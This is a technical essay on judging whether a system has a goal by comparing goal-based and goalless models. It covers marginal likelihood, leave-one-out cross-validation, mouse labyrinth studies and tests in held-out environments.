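A different objection applies even when the observer names the goal in advance and follows the procedure correctly. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) show in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that leave-one-out may give only weak support to a simple model that is exactly true, however much data agree with it. In one example, they compare a model with two equally likely outcomes to a model whose probability θ is unknown. In the maze, the first is the noise model and the second is the goal-based model with a named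 exit.

Take data that fit the noise model perfectly, with exactly half of $n$ turns going toward the exit. Removing any turn leaves one fewer of its kind among the remaining $n-1$, so the goal-based model always gives the held-out turn slightly less than ½:

$$\frac{n/2}{n+1},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta_{\text{noise}-\text{goal}}=n\ln\frac{n+1}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;1 .$$

With more turns, the goal-based model's estimate of θ gets closer to ½ and its disadvantage on each turn shrinks to about $1/n$, so the total over $n$ turns stays near 1 nat. The noise model's lead is 0.98 nats after 20 turns and 0.9995 after 1,000, and it never reaches 1. If an observer converts that lead into a weight on the noise model, as Gronau and Wagenmakers do, the weight never exceeds 73 percent. Jeffreys described evidence of that strength as "not worth more than a bare comment."

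The log Bayes factor for the same data keeps growing, but slowly. It favors the noise model by 1.3 nats after 20 turns, 3.2 after 1,000 and 6.7 after a million.

The problem also affects a system that never makes a mistake. Under one model, the system always turns toward the exit, while another model gives θ a uniform prior. After n correct turns, leave-one-out favors the stricter model by less than 1 nat, whereas the log Bayes factor is $\ln(n+1)$. If θ instead has a Beta(a, b) prior, from a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, the stricter model's leave-one-out lead approaches b nats as n grows. When a and b are both ½, the lead starts above half a nat and declines toward it, so each further correct turn slightly reduces the support for the model that predicted it with certainty.

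Gronau and Wagenmakers trace the bias to the training data. Fitting to all but one of the observations helps a flexible model predict the last one, but it doesn't help a model with no parameters to adjust. They suggest penalizing flexible models for this advance information, or shrinking the share of data used for fitting as the sample grows. They also point out that in large samples leave-one-out becomes equivalent to AIC, which subtracts 1 nat from the maximum log likelihood for each adjustable parameter. For the named exit in the maze, AIC gives a lead of 1.62 nats, very close to the 1.64 from leave-one-out. Like BIC, AIC has no penalty for picking one exit from a list.

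Vehtari, Simpson, Yao and Gelman replied in the same journal in 2019. They argued that the version being criticized conflicted with a long literature on how to use leave-one-out well, and that analysts should stop looking for a single number that decides between models. Gronau and Wagenmakers anticipate a further defense, that simple models are never exactly true in real applications, just as no mouse turns with a probability of exactly ½ at every junction.

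The defense seems right where the aim is prediction. Once the goal-based model has learned that θ is about ½, it forecasts as well as the noise model, so an observer loses almost nothing by using it. The defense is weaker where the aim is to find out whether a goal exists. A model with θ near ½ is goal-based in name only, yet leave-one-out will hardly penalize it. An observer who uses leave-one-out to test for a goal should therefore check the fitted error rate as well as the score, because a goal-based model that matches the noise model's score by imitating it is no evidence of a goal.

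#### How far to trust the standard error

The standard error can be badly wrong when two models make similar predictions. In the balanced case above, with 10 matches in 20 turns, the goal-based model gives every held-out turn a probability of 10/21, whether it was a match or a miss. The 20 differences are identical, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the goal-based model's loss of 0.98 nats were certain. But when fitted to all 20 turns, the goal-based model gives the next turn a probability of exactly ½, the same as the noise model, so it has no real disadvantage in forecasting that turn.

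This also makes the −0.90 for the average over 64 exits less impressive than it looks, even though it is more than two standard errors from zero. After being fitted to all 20 turns, the averaged model gives a turn toward the leading exit a probability of only 0.536, close to chance. Over 20 new turns, without further updating, it would lose about 0.05 nats on average if the system turned at random and gain about 0.7 if the system turned toward that exit three times out of four.

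The standard error of 2.18 for the named exit is about right. For a system with a true θ of 0.75, the leave-one-out total has a standard deviation of about 2.3 across repeated runs of 20 turns. But 20 turns is a small sample for the formula. Each difference takes one of only two values, and one more miss would cut the lead from 1.64 to 0.67.

All these calculations assume that the turns are independent, but a real animal's successive choices are not, so the standard error will usually be too small unless the observer calculates it from units larger than a single turn.

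### Predicting mice in a labyrinth

Several groups have used held-out prediction to compare goal-based models on the same recordings of mice. The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), in which Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues gave 20 mice, one at a time, free access to a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 127 nodes, made up of 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and for them one dead end supplied a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. These mice learned to find the water efficiently after about ten drinks, which is good reason to credit them with a goal. But even the thirsty mice spent 84 percent of their time in the maze exploring, and the others spent 95 percent.

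Rosenberg and colleagues modeled the exploration with Markov chains, in which the probability of the next action depends only on the current node and a few before it. The chains include no goals, so they are device models. The researchers fitted each chain to 80 percent of an animal's path and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. Longer histories soon led to overfitting, because the number of possible histories triples with each extra node and most then occur once or never. The best version kept a long history only where it had occurred often enough to estimate a probability.

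That version left an average uncertainty of 1.237 bits about each choice at a junction, compared with 1.585 bits for guessing among three equally likely options. In nats, the chain scored −0.86 per choice and guessing scored −1.10. A simpler device model used only four numbers for the mouse's tendencies to keep going forward, to alternate left and right turns, and to leave a straight corridor for a side branch. It left about 18 percent more uncertainty than the chain.

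The simpler model shows why a goal-based explanation needs to be compared with a good model that has no goal. The mice visited some dead ends more than ten times as often as others, and mice without a water reward went to the outermost dead ends 2.2 times as often as the innermost ones. Simulated walkers with only the four turning biases favored the outer dead ends by a factor of 1.97, and their visits accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the mice's visits. Without this comparison, one could explain the mice's pattern by supposing that the outer dead ends were more rewarding.

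Rosenberg and colleagues excluded from the test the behavior that most suggests a goal, direct runs to the water and to the exit, because they considered it fully predictable. But a run only counts as direct once the mouse has arrived, so a forecaster would have to work out during the run that it was direct. Rosenberg and colleagues also compared the chains with other goalless models and with chance, but not with any goal-based model.

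Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, took the opposite approach. They represented a mouse's reward function as a blend of a few "goal maps," each assigning a reward to every node, and let the blend change gradually during a trip. For the thirsty mice, they fitted the model to 160 trajectories and held out 40. The fitted model had one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at home, and the weight shifted from the water map to the home map as the trip went on.

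Ashwood and colleagues' model, in which rewards change over time, predicted the held-out trajectories much better than a random policy and two inverse reinforcement learning methods with fixed rewards. This is evidence that changing rewards predict better than fixed ones. It is only weak evidence that rewards were needed at all, because the random policy was the only rival without a reward. Ashwood and colleagues had also used a clustering algorithm to select similar trajectories before holding some out, which makes the held-out ones easier to predict than an ordinary trip. They also chose settings such as the number of maps by their score on held-out trajectories. If these were the same trajectories as in the final comparison, the model's score is somewhat too high.

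In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) replaced the gradual blend with sudden switches between separate reward functions, which they call intentions. Their model scored higher than the gradual model on a held-out 20 percent of the trajectories from the same maze. The only other comparison was again with a random policy. The Markov chain in their model governs switches between intentions, so it can't stand in for a goalless chain that predicts actions directly. To check that the better score didn't just reflect more parameters, Zhu and colleagues also calculated BIC, which was best with two intentions.

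They also applied the method to a second task, in which nine mice chose between two water spouts and the rewarded side changed from time to time. Here they held out whole sessions in five folds, and the competing models included an established model of how mice learn from rewards in this task. That model is a much stronger baseline than random choice, although it too assumes that the mice respond to reward.

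The most recent of these labyrinth comparisons is by Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. Their model, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network to summarize the path so far and determine which of three intentions is active. They compared it mainly with SWIRL, a 2025 method by Ke and colleagues in which both the rewards and the switches between them can depend on the mouse's recent locations. Like Ke and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's paths into 238 segments of 500 steps. In five-fold cross-validation, PRISM had a test log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step in nats, as they appear to be, PRISM gave a typical action a probability of about 0.52 and SWIRL gave it about 0.48.

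The other two competing models also inferred rewards, so the comparison included no model without a goal. The 238 segments came from only ten mice, so unless the folds kept each mouse's segments together, the models were tested on mice that were also in the training data.

A more serious concern is that, in the labyrinth experiment, the network's input at each step includes both the mouse's location and the action it took there, which is the action the model is supposed to predict. Suppose one intention strongly favors turning left and another turning right. When the input includes a left turn, the network can select the first intention, and the model then gives that turn a high probability without having predicted it. If the test scores use the same input, they don't measure true prediction. The score rose with every added intention, from −0.87 with one to −0.52 with six. This could be real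 improvement, but such a leak would have the same effect, because more intentions give the network more ways to match an action already in its input.

A rough calculation suggests that leaving a model without goals out of the comparison could matter. The Markov chain's score of −0.86 covers only junctions, whereas PRISM's score covers every step, including those at dead ends, where the mouse can do little except turn back. An unbiased random walker would spend about a quarter of its steps at dead ends. If the chain scored −0.86 on three-quarters of the steps and close to zero on the rest, its average would be about −0.64, almost the same as PRISM's. The two scores come from different selections of mice and behavior, so this doesn't show that the chain predicts as well as PRISM. But we can't tell from the published numbers whether the inferred goals predict behavior better than turning habits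 alone.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) nonetheless built on such goals in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*. They divided the labyrinth paths into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, and inferred a reward function for each. They then treated these rewards as "effective ground truth" for testing their own method because the resulting policies closely matched the mice's behavior. A good model without goals could also match the behavior, so the match is weak evidence that the rewards are real.

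In all of these labyrinth studies, the test paths came from the same maze as the fitting data. A model can therefore score well by learning which way mice usually turn at each of the 127 nodes, whether or not it has identified what they want. Those learned turns would be much less useful for predicting paths through a different layout. Suitable data for such a test are starting to appear. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* reports on eight mice trained on four maze layouts in turn.

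## Why the two standards disagree and what question each answers

The marginal likelihood and the held-out log score are both sums of the log probabilities that a model assigned to what happened. They differ in how much behavior the model had learned from when it made each forecast.

### The marginal likelihood as a running total

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this chain rule into a sum:

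$$\ln p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid M)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M).$$

The terms on the right are a series of forecasts. The model predicts the first observation from its prior alone, updates, predicts the second, and continues until it predicts the last observation from all the others. The log marginal likelihood is therefore also a total log score, as Kass and Raftery pointed out.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, use this to connect the two standards exactly. In leave-p-out cross-validation, the observer holds out every possible set of $p$ observations in turn, fits the model to the other $n-p$, and averages the log scores of the held-out observations. If $S_{\text{CV}}(p)$ is that average per observation, then

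$$\ln p(D\mid M)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S_{\text{CV}}(p).$$

The proof assumes that the model treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. Applying the chain rule to the data therefore gives the same total in each of the $n!$ possible orders, and the average over orders equals that total. This average can be calculated one position at a time. At position $i$, the model is conditioned on $i-1$ observations and predicts one of the rest, and every such combination occurs equally often across the orders. The average at position $i$ is therefore the leave-p-out score for $p=n-i+1$, and adding up the positions gives the result. For 20 observations, the sum covers 1,048,575 different held-out sets, but it can be computed with a single integral.

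Leave-one-out takes only the term for $p=1$ and multiplies it by $n$. For the maze with the exit named in advance, we can compare that term with the others:

| Turns already learned from | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-based model's average lead over noise on a held-out turn (nats) | 0 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.082 |

The 20 terms, for training on 0 through 19 turns, add up to the log Bayes factor of 1.17. Multiplying the last term by 20 gives the leave-one-out total of 1.64. The two differ by 0.47 nats because the goal-based model had to learn the error rate. The marginal likelihood includes the model's weak early forecasts, while leave-one-out scores its forecast of each turn after training on the other 19.

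The equality fails for models in which order matters. If a system can switch goals partway, as the triangle on the grid did, it is strange to train on a random subset of its steps. The chain rule still holds when the steps are in their original order, so the log marginal likelihood is still a sum of forecast scores, each for predicting one step from those before it. But it no longer equals a sum of cross-validation scores.

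### Paying for a vague prior

Early forecasts rely mostly on the prior. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5 percent of the available data. They show the effect by fitting constant, linear and quadratic models to 100 observations scattered around a straight line with a slope of 0.5. The coefficients other than the intercept have a normal prior centered on zero. In the table, higher scores (those closer to zero) are better.

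| Score | Constant | Straight line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood, prior variance 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| Log marginal likelihood, prior variance 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| After training on 10 percent, prior variance 10,000 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |
| After training on 90 percent, prior variance 10,000 | −153.06 | −149.35 | −149.53 |

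The marginal likelihood is highest for the straight line under the moderate prior, but for the constant, by 2 nats, under the very vague prior. The width of the prior explains almost all of this change. Raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide, which should lower the log marginal likelihood by about ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for each coefficient the prior applies to. The straight line has one such coefficient and loses 4.55 nats, and the quadratic has two and loses 9.13.

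The last two rows use the remedy Fong and Holmes propose. The model first trains on part of the data without being scored. The observer then calculates the marginal likelihood of the rest, averages it over many random splits, and rescales it to the size of the full data set. Ten observations are enough to replace the vague prior with a reasonable estimate of the slope, and the straight line then scores best under every prior they tried.

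They found the same pattern in diabetes data from 332 people, where they tested whether a measure of family history improves predictions. The marginal likelihood favored including the measure by 1.07 nats, but when they made the prior variance ten times as large, it favored leaving it out by 0.05 nats. The estimated effect of family history was practically the same with both priors. When they first trained the models on 10 percent of the data, the comparison favored including family history by 1.5 nats with the narrower prior and 1.4 with the wider one.

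The amount of preparatory training to allow is a matter of judgment and can affect the answer. In the polynomial example, the straight line leads the quadratic by 1.39 nats after training on 10 percent of the data but by only 0.18 after training on 90 percent. By then the quadratic has learned that its extra coefficient is close to zero, just as the goal-based model in the maze could learn to imitate the noise model. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 proof by Jun Shao that, in a linear model selection problem, leave-one-out does not reliably find the true model even with unlimited data. Cross-validation can reliably find it only if the held-out share of the data approaches 100 percent as the sample grows.

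### Testing a hypothesis and choosing a trained model

*Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* simulates rolls of a 100-sided die to show how the two standards usually behave as data accumulate. It compares a model that gives every face a probability of 1/100 with one that learns each face's probability from the rolls. When the die was biased, with half the faces three times as likely as the other half, both standards favored the learning model. When the die was fair, the log Bayes factor kept moving toward the fair-die model over 10,000 rolls, but the leave-one-out difference stayed roughly flat.

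The cause is the same as when the noise model was true in the maze, but here the richer model has 99 free parameters instead of one. On average, each parameter lowers that model's leave-one-out total by about half a nat, however large the number of rolls $N$, but shifts the log Bayes factor against it by an amount that grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. Leave-one-out should therefore favor the fair die by about 50 nats at every $N$. (The essay's prediction that the flat line lies near zero seems too low.) With a uniform prior on the faces' probabilities, the log Bayes factor should average about 80 nats in favor of the fair die after 1,000 rolls and nearly 190 after 10,000.

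*Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* concludes that cross-validation measures how well a model will predict more data of the same kind. A model that was wrong at first and learned the right answer scores as well as one that was right from the start. That is fine for many purposes, but the fair-die model also implies that the die is symmetrical, which someone could check with calipers, while the learning model implies nothing about the die's shape. If two models forecast the same rolls but differ about the die, it can be worth knowing which is more probable.

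*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* makes a similar distinction for machine learning. Its example of a hypothesis test is the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory could not fully explain. General relativity was consistent with the observed orbit and could have explained few others, whereas an undiscovered planet or a modified law of gravity could have explained many, so general relativity has a much higher marginal likelihood. How well the theory would do after being adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit was not in question. But an engineer choosing between neural networks will use them only after training, so it matters little how well they would have predicted the data before training.

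One model may start with a very wide range of possibilities, most of them bad, and narrow them down after a few observations. Another may start with many mediocre possibilities and never arrive at a good one. The second model can have the higher marginal likelihood and still predict new data worse. The paper reports that among trained neural network architectures, the marginal likelihood can even be negatively correlated with performance on new data. Its examples with large networks rely on Laplace's approximation, which the paper criticizes, so the approximation may cause some of the mismatch.

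The two papers disagree about whether sensitivity to the prior is a fault. Fong and Holmes think it may be inappropriate to penalize a model because an analyst found it hard to choose a prior. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* treats the prior as part of the hypothesis under test, so the marginal likelihood should depend on it. For goals, it seems reasonable to decide this by where the prior came from. If the observer listed 64 exits because the maze has 64 and the system could have been heading for any of them, poor early forecasts fairly count against that hypothesis. If the prior on the error rate was just a software default, poor early forecasts mostly show that the default was badly chosen.

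The compromise in that paper is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first $m-1$ terms of the running total:

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M)=\ln p(y_m,\dots,y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1},M).$$

This is almost the same as scoring after preparatory training, except that the basic version uses a single ordering of the data. It tracked performance on new data better than the full marginal likelihood did. It can also change the result in the maze. Suppose the observer considers all 64 exits and the system turns toward the same one three times out of four. After 40 turns, the full log Bayes factor still favors noise by 0.38 nats. On the last 20 turns alone, after the models have learned from the first 20, the goal-based model leads by 0.77 nats. The full score still favors noise because the goal-based model's better recent forecasts have not yet made up for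 its early losses.

Neither version protects against a prior that the observer built from the data. A model that puts all its prior weight on exactly what the system did will have a very high marginal likelihood but may predict nothing else. In the paper's less extreme case, a neural network sets a model's average prediction in advance, and the researcher tunes the network to raise the marginal likelihood. The tuned model fitted the training points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. Tuning a model to raise its conditional marginal likelihood carries the same risk, because the later data then also influence the choice of model.

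### When the better forecaster is still behind

The maze after 40 turns is a small example of the catch-up phenomenon, which van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) describe in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*. Their example uses the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the one before it, and another uses the previous two. The two-character model has far more probabilities to learn, so it predicts worse for about the first 100,000 characters and falls some 40,000 bits (about 28,000 nats) behind. After that it predicts better, but it doesn't make up the deficit until about character 310,000.

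For those 210,000 characters, the Bayes factor favors the model that is now worse at predicting. Averaging the two models by their posterior probabilities doesn't help, because nearly all the weight stays on the simpler model until the other one catches up. Held-out prediction would favor the two-character model much sooner.

Goal-based models with detailed reward functions are likely to have the same problem. A reward for every node of a labyrinth takes longer to learn than four turning tendencies, so a goal-based model could start predicting a mouse's behavior better than the simpler device model well before it overtakes that model in marginal likelihood. An observer who reports only the final marginal likelihoods will miss this change, but plotting them over time would show the device model's lead starting to shrink as soon as the goal-based model predicts better.

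Van Erven and colleagues propose a method that makes the switch automatically. They put a prior on sequences of models, such as "use the simple model for the first 100,000 characters and the richer one afterward," and update it by Bayes' rule. On the novel, the method uses the simpler model at first and changes to the richer one almost as soon as that one predicts better. This resembles the goal-based model that allowed the triangle to change balloons, except that the source of the data stays the same and only the best model for predicting it changes, whereas the triangle changed its goal.

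Some Bayesians objected that the example only shows bad models giving bad results. They have a point, because anyone who believed the models and priors would have given the usual Bayesian average a probability of at most $2^{-40000}$ of falling 40,000 bits behind the switching method. Van Erven and colleagues reply that people often have to work with wrong models and may never find the correct prior, so they should get the best predictions they can from the models they have. That reply is persuasive for forecasting, but it is little help to an observer who wants to read a posterior probability as the chance that a system has a goal, because the phenomenon is a sign that the assumptions behind that probability were wrong.

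More generally, there is a trade-off between finding the true model and predicting as well as possible. A method is *consistent* if, when one of the candidates is true, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as data accumulate. Bayes factors and BIC are usually consistent. Leave-one-out and AIC often aren't, but they tend to predict better when the truth is too complicated for any candidate and richer models keep getting closer to it. In 2005 Yuhong Yang showed that in some regression problems no method can both be consistent and achieve the best possible guarantee on its prediction error. Van Erven and colleagues prove that their switching method does both in certain other settings. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the two results are compatible because theirs concerns prediction error summed over the whole sequence, while Yang's concerns the error at each sample size.

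Van Erven and colleagues argue that consistency matters because scientists often want to know whether one thing depends on another at all, and sometimes it doesn't. They therefore reject the objection, raised in the dispute over Gronau and Wagenmakers' examples, that consistency is pointless because no candidate is ever exactly true. For example, an observer might ask whether a system's turns depend on where an exit is. If the system is a wheel that happens to roll toward the exit, its turns don't depend on the exit at all, and the observer would want a method that settles on this answer as evidence accumulates.

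### Recovering a model that is known to be true

When the data come from a simulation, a researcher knows which model is true and can count how often each criterion selects it. Healy and Park (2022), in *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, did this for seven models of how people play games. All seven assume that players choose actions for their payoffs and sometimes make errors. They differ mainly in what players expect of their opponents. In level-k models, for example, each player assumes that the opponent reasons one step less deeply than they do. In quantal response equilibrium, all players choose better-paying actions more often and correctly expect the others to do the same.

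Healy and Park simulated 3,000 players from each of seven models, with each player playing 12 games with three possible actions. They compared all the models on each player separately. Averaged over the seven models, leave-one-out picked the true model as the sole winner for 13 percent of players, two-fold cross-validation for 15 percent, BIC for 42 percent and AIC for 43 percent. Many of the cross-validation failures were ties, because a simulated player who never made an error often behaved exactly as several models predicted. No criterion could have identified the right one from fit alone. AIC and BIC avoided most ties by favoring models with fewer parameters, which helped only when the true model was one of those.

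Comparing just two models gave better results, with some striking exceptions. In the table, single-error models assume that an error is never the best action, while double-error models allow a player to choose the best action by accident. A cognitive hierarchy player expects a mix of opponents who all reason less deeply than the player does.

| True model | Rival | True model wins, leave-one-out | True model wins, BIC |
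|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, double-error | Quantal response | 95% | 98% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, single-error | Quantal response | 46% | 77% |
| Quantal response | Level-k, single-error | 49% | 98% |
| Quantal response | Level-k, double-error | 24% | 99% |

Healy and Park traced about 84 percent of the cognitive hierarchy model's losses to what they call infinite penalties. When that model fits 11 games perfectly, its best-fitting error rate is zero, so it gives probability zero to any error in the twelfth. One such error produces a log score of minus infinity, and the true model loses however well it did elsewhere. Quantal response lost to the level-k models for a different reason. The level-k models included a player who follows the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and many simulated quantal response players did the same. When one of these players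 took an action that had a low probability in equilibrium, the quantal response model treated it as an error, overestimated the error rate and then predicted the other games badly.

These results don't show that the marginal likelihood is better than prediction. Healy and Park calculated BIC, not the marginal likelihood, and AIC, which is designed for prediction, also avoided the infinite penalties. The penalties come from using a single best-fitting error rate. The Bayesian forecasts in the maze average over error rates, so they never give an error a probability of zero, even after a perfect run. Leave-one-out with these averaged forecasts would have avoided the penalties too.

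More data did not always help. Under leave-one-out, quantal response beat the level-k models less often with 12 games than with four, partly because the level-k models were more likely to receive an infinite penalty when there were few games. BIC had difficulties in a second set of simulations, where players chose from many more actions. Its penalty depends only on the number of parameters and the sample size, although a model is harder to overfit when it has to predict one action among hundreds. Healy and Park advise researchers to test their comparison on simulated data before applying it to real data. For goals, that would mean simulating a system that acts at random, one that follows fixed reactions and one that pursues a goal, then checking whether the chosen criterion can tell them apart with the amount of data available. Their study did not test this, since all its players had goals.

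### What someone claims when they name a goal

On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. The natural test is therefore how well the goal predicts held-out behavior. An observer may need time to learn the goal, as we often do with a stranger's aims, and that doesn't count against the system having one. But the goal still has to predict better than the available alternatives. Dennett's example of a lectern that wants to stay put fails this requirement, because we can already predict that the lectern will stay put without giving it a goal.

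Other people mean that something about how the system works, or how it came to be, produced the behavior because of the behavior's results. *Discovering Agents* uses a definition of this kind, which depends on what the system would have done if its actions had had different effects. After enough observation, a fixed-rule model and a planner model may forecast the behavior equally well, but at most one of them correctly describes what produced it. Posterior probability is the natural measure here because it applies to hypotheses about the source of the data. It can also take account of evidence from outside the data, such as knowing that an engineer trained the system to reach a particular exit.

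The posterior probability has limits, though. If a device model specifies in advance the exact turns a perfect planner would make, both models give the observed turns the same probability. The Bayes factor is 1, and more turns of the same kind will never help distinguish between them. The observer's opinion then depends on the prior or on other evidence, like the calipers for the die. The posterior probability also assumes that one of the candidates is true. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, considers this overoptimistic in most applications and prefers to interpret it as the probability that a model is the most useful candidate. Even then, a value close to 1 may only mean that the other models are worse.

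The division is less clean on Mattei's reading, where the marginal likelihood also measures usefulness. Someone who considers goals only convenient fictions can still compare models by their marginal likelihoods to see how well each one forecast the behavior from the beginning. But they have no particular reason to care about the early forecasts if they will only use the model after fitting it. Someone who believes the goal is real does have a reason, provided the prior reflects what they actually expected. If the system had the goal all along, a hypothesis that included it should have predicted well from the first step.

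Philosophers of science have a similar disagreement about whether a theory gains more support from predicting an observation than from accommodating it, which means being built to fit it. Some hold that only predictions count, and others that it makes no difference whether the theory or the observation came first. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting. If so, inferring a goal from the behavior it is meant to explain isn't always a mistake. An observer who picks the best-fitting of 64 exits and reports only its fit has no guard against overfitting, but one who averages the fit over all 64 does.

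However, averaging guards against a lucky fit only if the list includes every goal the observer considered. It can't correct for another hundred goals that the observer dropped after seeing the turns. New behavior exposes a lucky fit whether or not the observer recorded all the goals they tried, which is a strong practical reason to want held-out data, even for someone asking whether the explanation is true.

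Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, doubts that either standard can settle a scientific question. Replying to Gronau and Wagenmakers, she gives an artificial example in which the Bayes factor gives a seemingly absurd result. One model is the law that every trial succeeds, and the other allows any success rate between 0 and 1. If a single trial in a million fails, the law has a marginal likelihood of zero and loses with certainty, though most scientists would consider it very nearly right. Adding an error rate to the law would solve this problem. Navarro herself calls the example silly and argues that such toy cases show little about how a method performs in research, where every model is wrong in ways that nobody fully understands.

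Her deeper objection is that statisticians usually test a model on new data from the same process, while scientists value theories that anticipate the results of different experiments. She cites the Rescorla-Wagner model of how animals learn to associate events. It fitted the results of existing experiments, but she considers it a milestone because it predicted effects that researchers had not yet looked for.

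In an example from her own work, a model passed the statistical test but failed in this other sense. People rated the similarity of nine items, which combined three shapes with three colors. By the best criterion she and her colleague Michael Lee had, four dimensions were enough to represent the ratings. But models built on that representation did very badly when people had to sort the same items into categories. People were attending to features such as "circle or not a circle", which the four dimensions did not represent separately. A good account of the new task needed six features, which there had been no reason to include based on the similarity ratings.

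Navarro concludes that it is probably impossible to estimate how a model will perform in experiments nobody has designed yet. This seems to be a sound objection to using any single number to measure how well a goal explains behavior in general. It is a weaker objection to testing a particular goal, because an observer can choose a new situation, work out what a system with that goal would do there, and check whether the system does it.

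## Testing a goal model in environments it was not fitted to

Someone who knows that a mouse wants water, and where the water is, can predict where the mouse will go in a maze it has never entered. A list of the turns it usually takes in a familiar maze can do well in ordinary cross-validation but is much less help in the new maze.

To test a goal-based model in a held-out environment, the observer infers a reward function $\hat R$ in the old environment, freezes it, and then works out again which actions serve it best in the new one. With Baker and colleagues' action rule, the forecast for a new environment $E'$ is

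$$p(a\mid s,\hat R,E')\;\propto\;e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the system can expect in $E'$ if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts well from then on. The reward and β keep their old values, but $Q$ changes, since a turn that used to lead to the water may now lead away from it. The rival forecast is a habit copied from the old environment. It comes from a device model, also frozen, that gives each action the same probability as before whenever its inputs are the same.

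In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe a case where only a new environment would expose the wrong model. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. If it gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, its total log score is −5.6 nats. A model with the correct goal will score worse than that if it gives each day's action a probability below about 0.945, which could happen if its account of how the person plans is slightly wrong. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model predicts that the person will keep doing boring tasks, while the second predicts that they will take the shortcut.

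Baker and colleagues ran a mild test of this kind when they asked people to predict a figure's route from a new starting point. In harder tests, the experimenter moves the walls, changes what the actions do, or changes what the system can gain.

### Designing and scoring the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the goal-based model and its rivals in the old environment, then freeze all their parameters, including the error rates.
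2. Look for new environments in which the frozen models make different forecasts.
3. Write the forecasts down before the system runs.
4. Run the system in several of these environments.
5. Add up the difference in log score separately for each environment.
6. Calculate the standard error from the environments, not from the individual steps.

The second step matters most. Suppose that turning right led toward the exit at all 20 junctions in the first maze, and the system turned right at 15 of them. A goal-based model in which the system heads for the exit would then give the data the same probability as a device model in which it tends to turn right, so no number of further trips through that maze would distinguish the two models.

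Suppose that in a new maze the exit lies to the left at 10 of the 20 junctions. Both models keep the probability of 16/22 that they got from 15 successes in 20. The goal-based model assigns it to a turn toward the exit, and the other model assigns it to a right turn. Where the exit is on the right, the two models make the same prediction, so those junctions don't affect the comparison. At each of the other ten, the model that gave the actual turn the higher probability scores ln(16/6), or 0.98 nats, more than the other. If the system turns toward the exit at eight of them, the goal-based model's total score is 5.9 nats higher.

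The observer can estimate how informative an environment will be before running any tests. If the goal-based model is right, each junction where the two models' predictions differ adds an average of 0.45 nats of evidence in its favor. A maze with ten such junctions should therefore provide about 4.5 nats, while a maze with only one would provide hardly enough evidence to justify building it.

Writing the forecasts down also forces the observer to specify the goal. In the first maze, "the north exit", "the exit with the lamp" and "the exit nearest the start" may all be the same exit, but in a new maze they can be three different ones. An observer who chooses among them after seeing the system's behavior has a good chance of finding one that fits, so it is better to enter each beforehand as a separate reward function with its own prior weight.

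Suppose the observer runs the system in five new mazes with 20 junctions each, and it turns toward the exit 19, 18, 18, 10 and 7 times. The goal-based model, with its probability frozen at 16/22, leads the noise model by 10.0 nats in total. If the observer treats the 100 turns as independent, the standard error is 4.4 and the lead looks fairly secure. If the observer treats the five mazes as the units, the standard error is 12.1, which is larger than the lead. The system apparently headed for the exit in three mazes and not in the other two, and watching more turns in the same five mazes would not show what it will do in a sixth. The separate scores for each maze are also useful because the two failures may have something in common.

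### Twenty fresh junctions

Suppose the best-matching of the 64 exits had a lamp over it, and the observer builds a new maze with 20 junctions and a lamp over one exit. The frozen goal-based model gives each turn toward the lamp a probability of 16/22, or 0.727. Relative to the noise model, it gains 0.375 nats for each turn toward the lamp and loses 0.606 nats for each turn away from it.

| Matches in 20 fresh turns | Goal-based model's lead over noise (nats) |
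|---|---|
| 10 | −2.3 |
| 12 | −0.4 |
| 13 | +0.6 |
| 15 | +2.6 |
| 18 | +5.5 |

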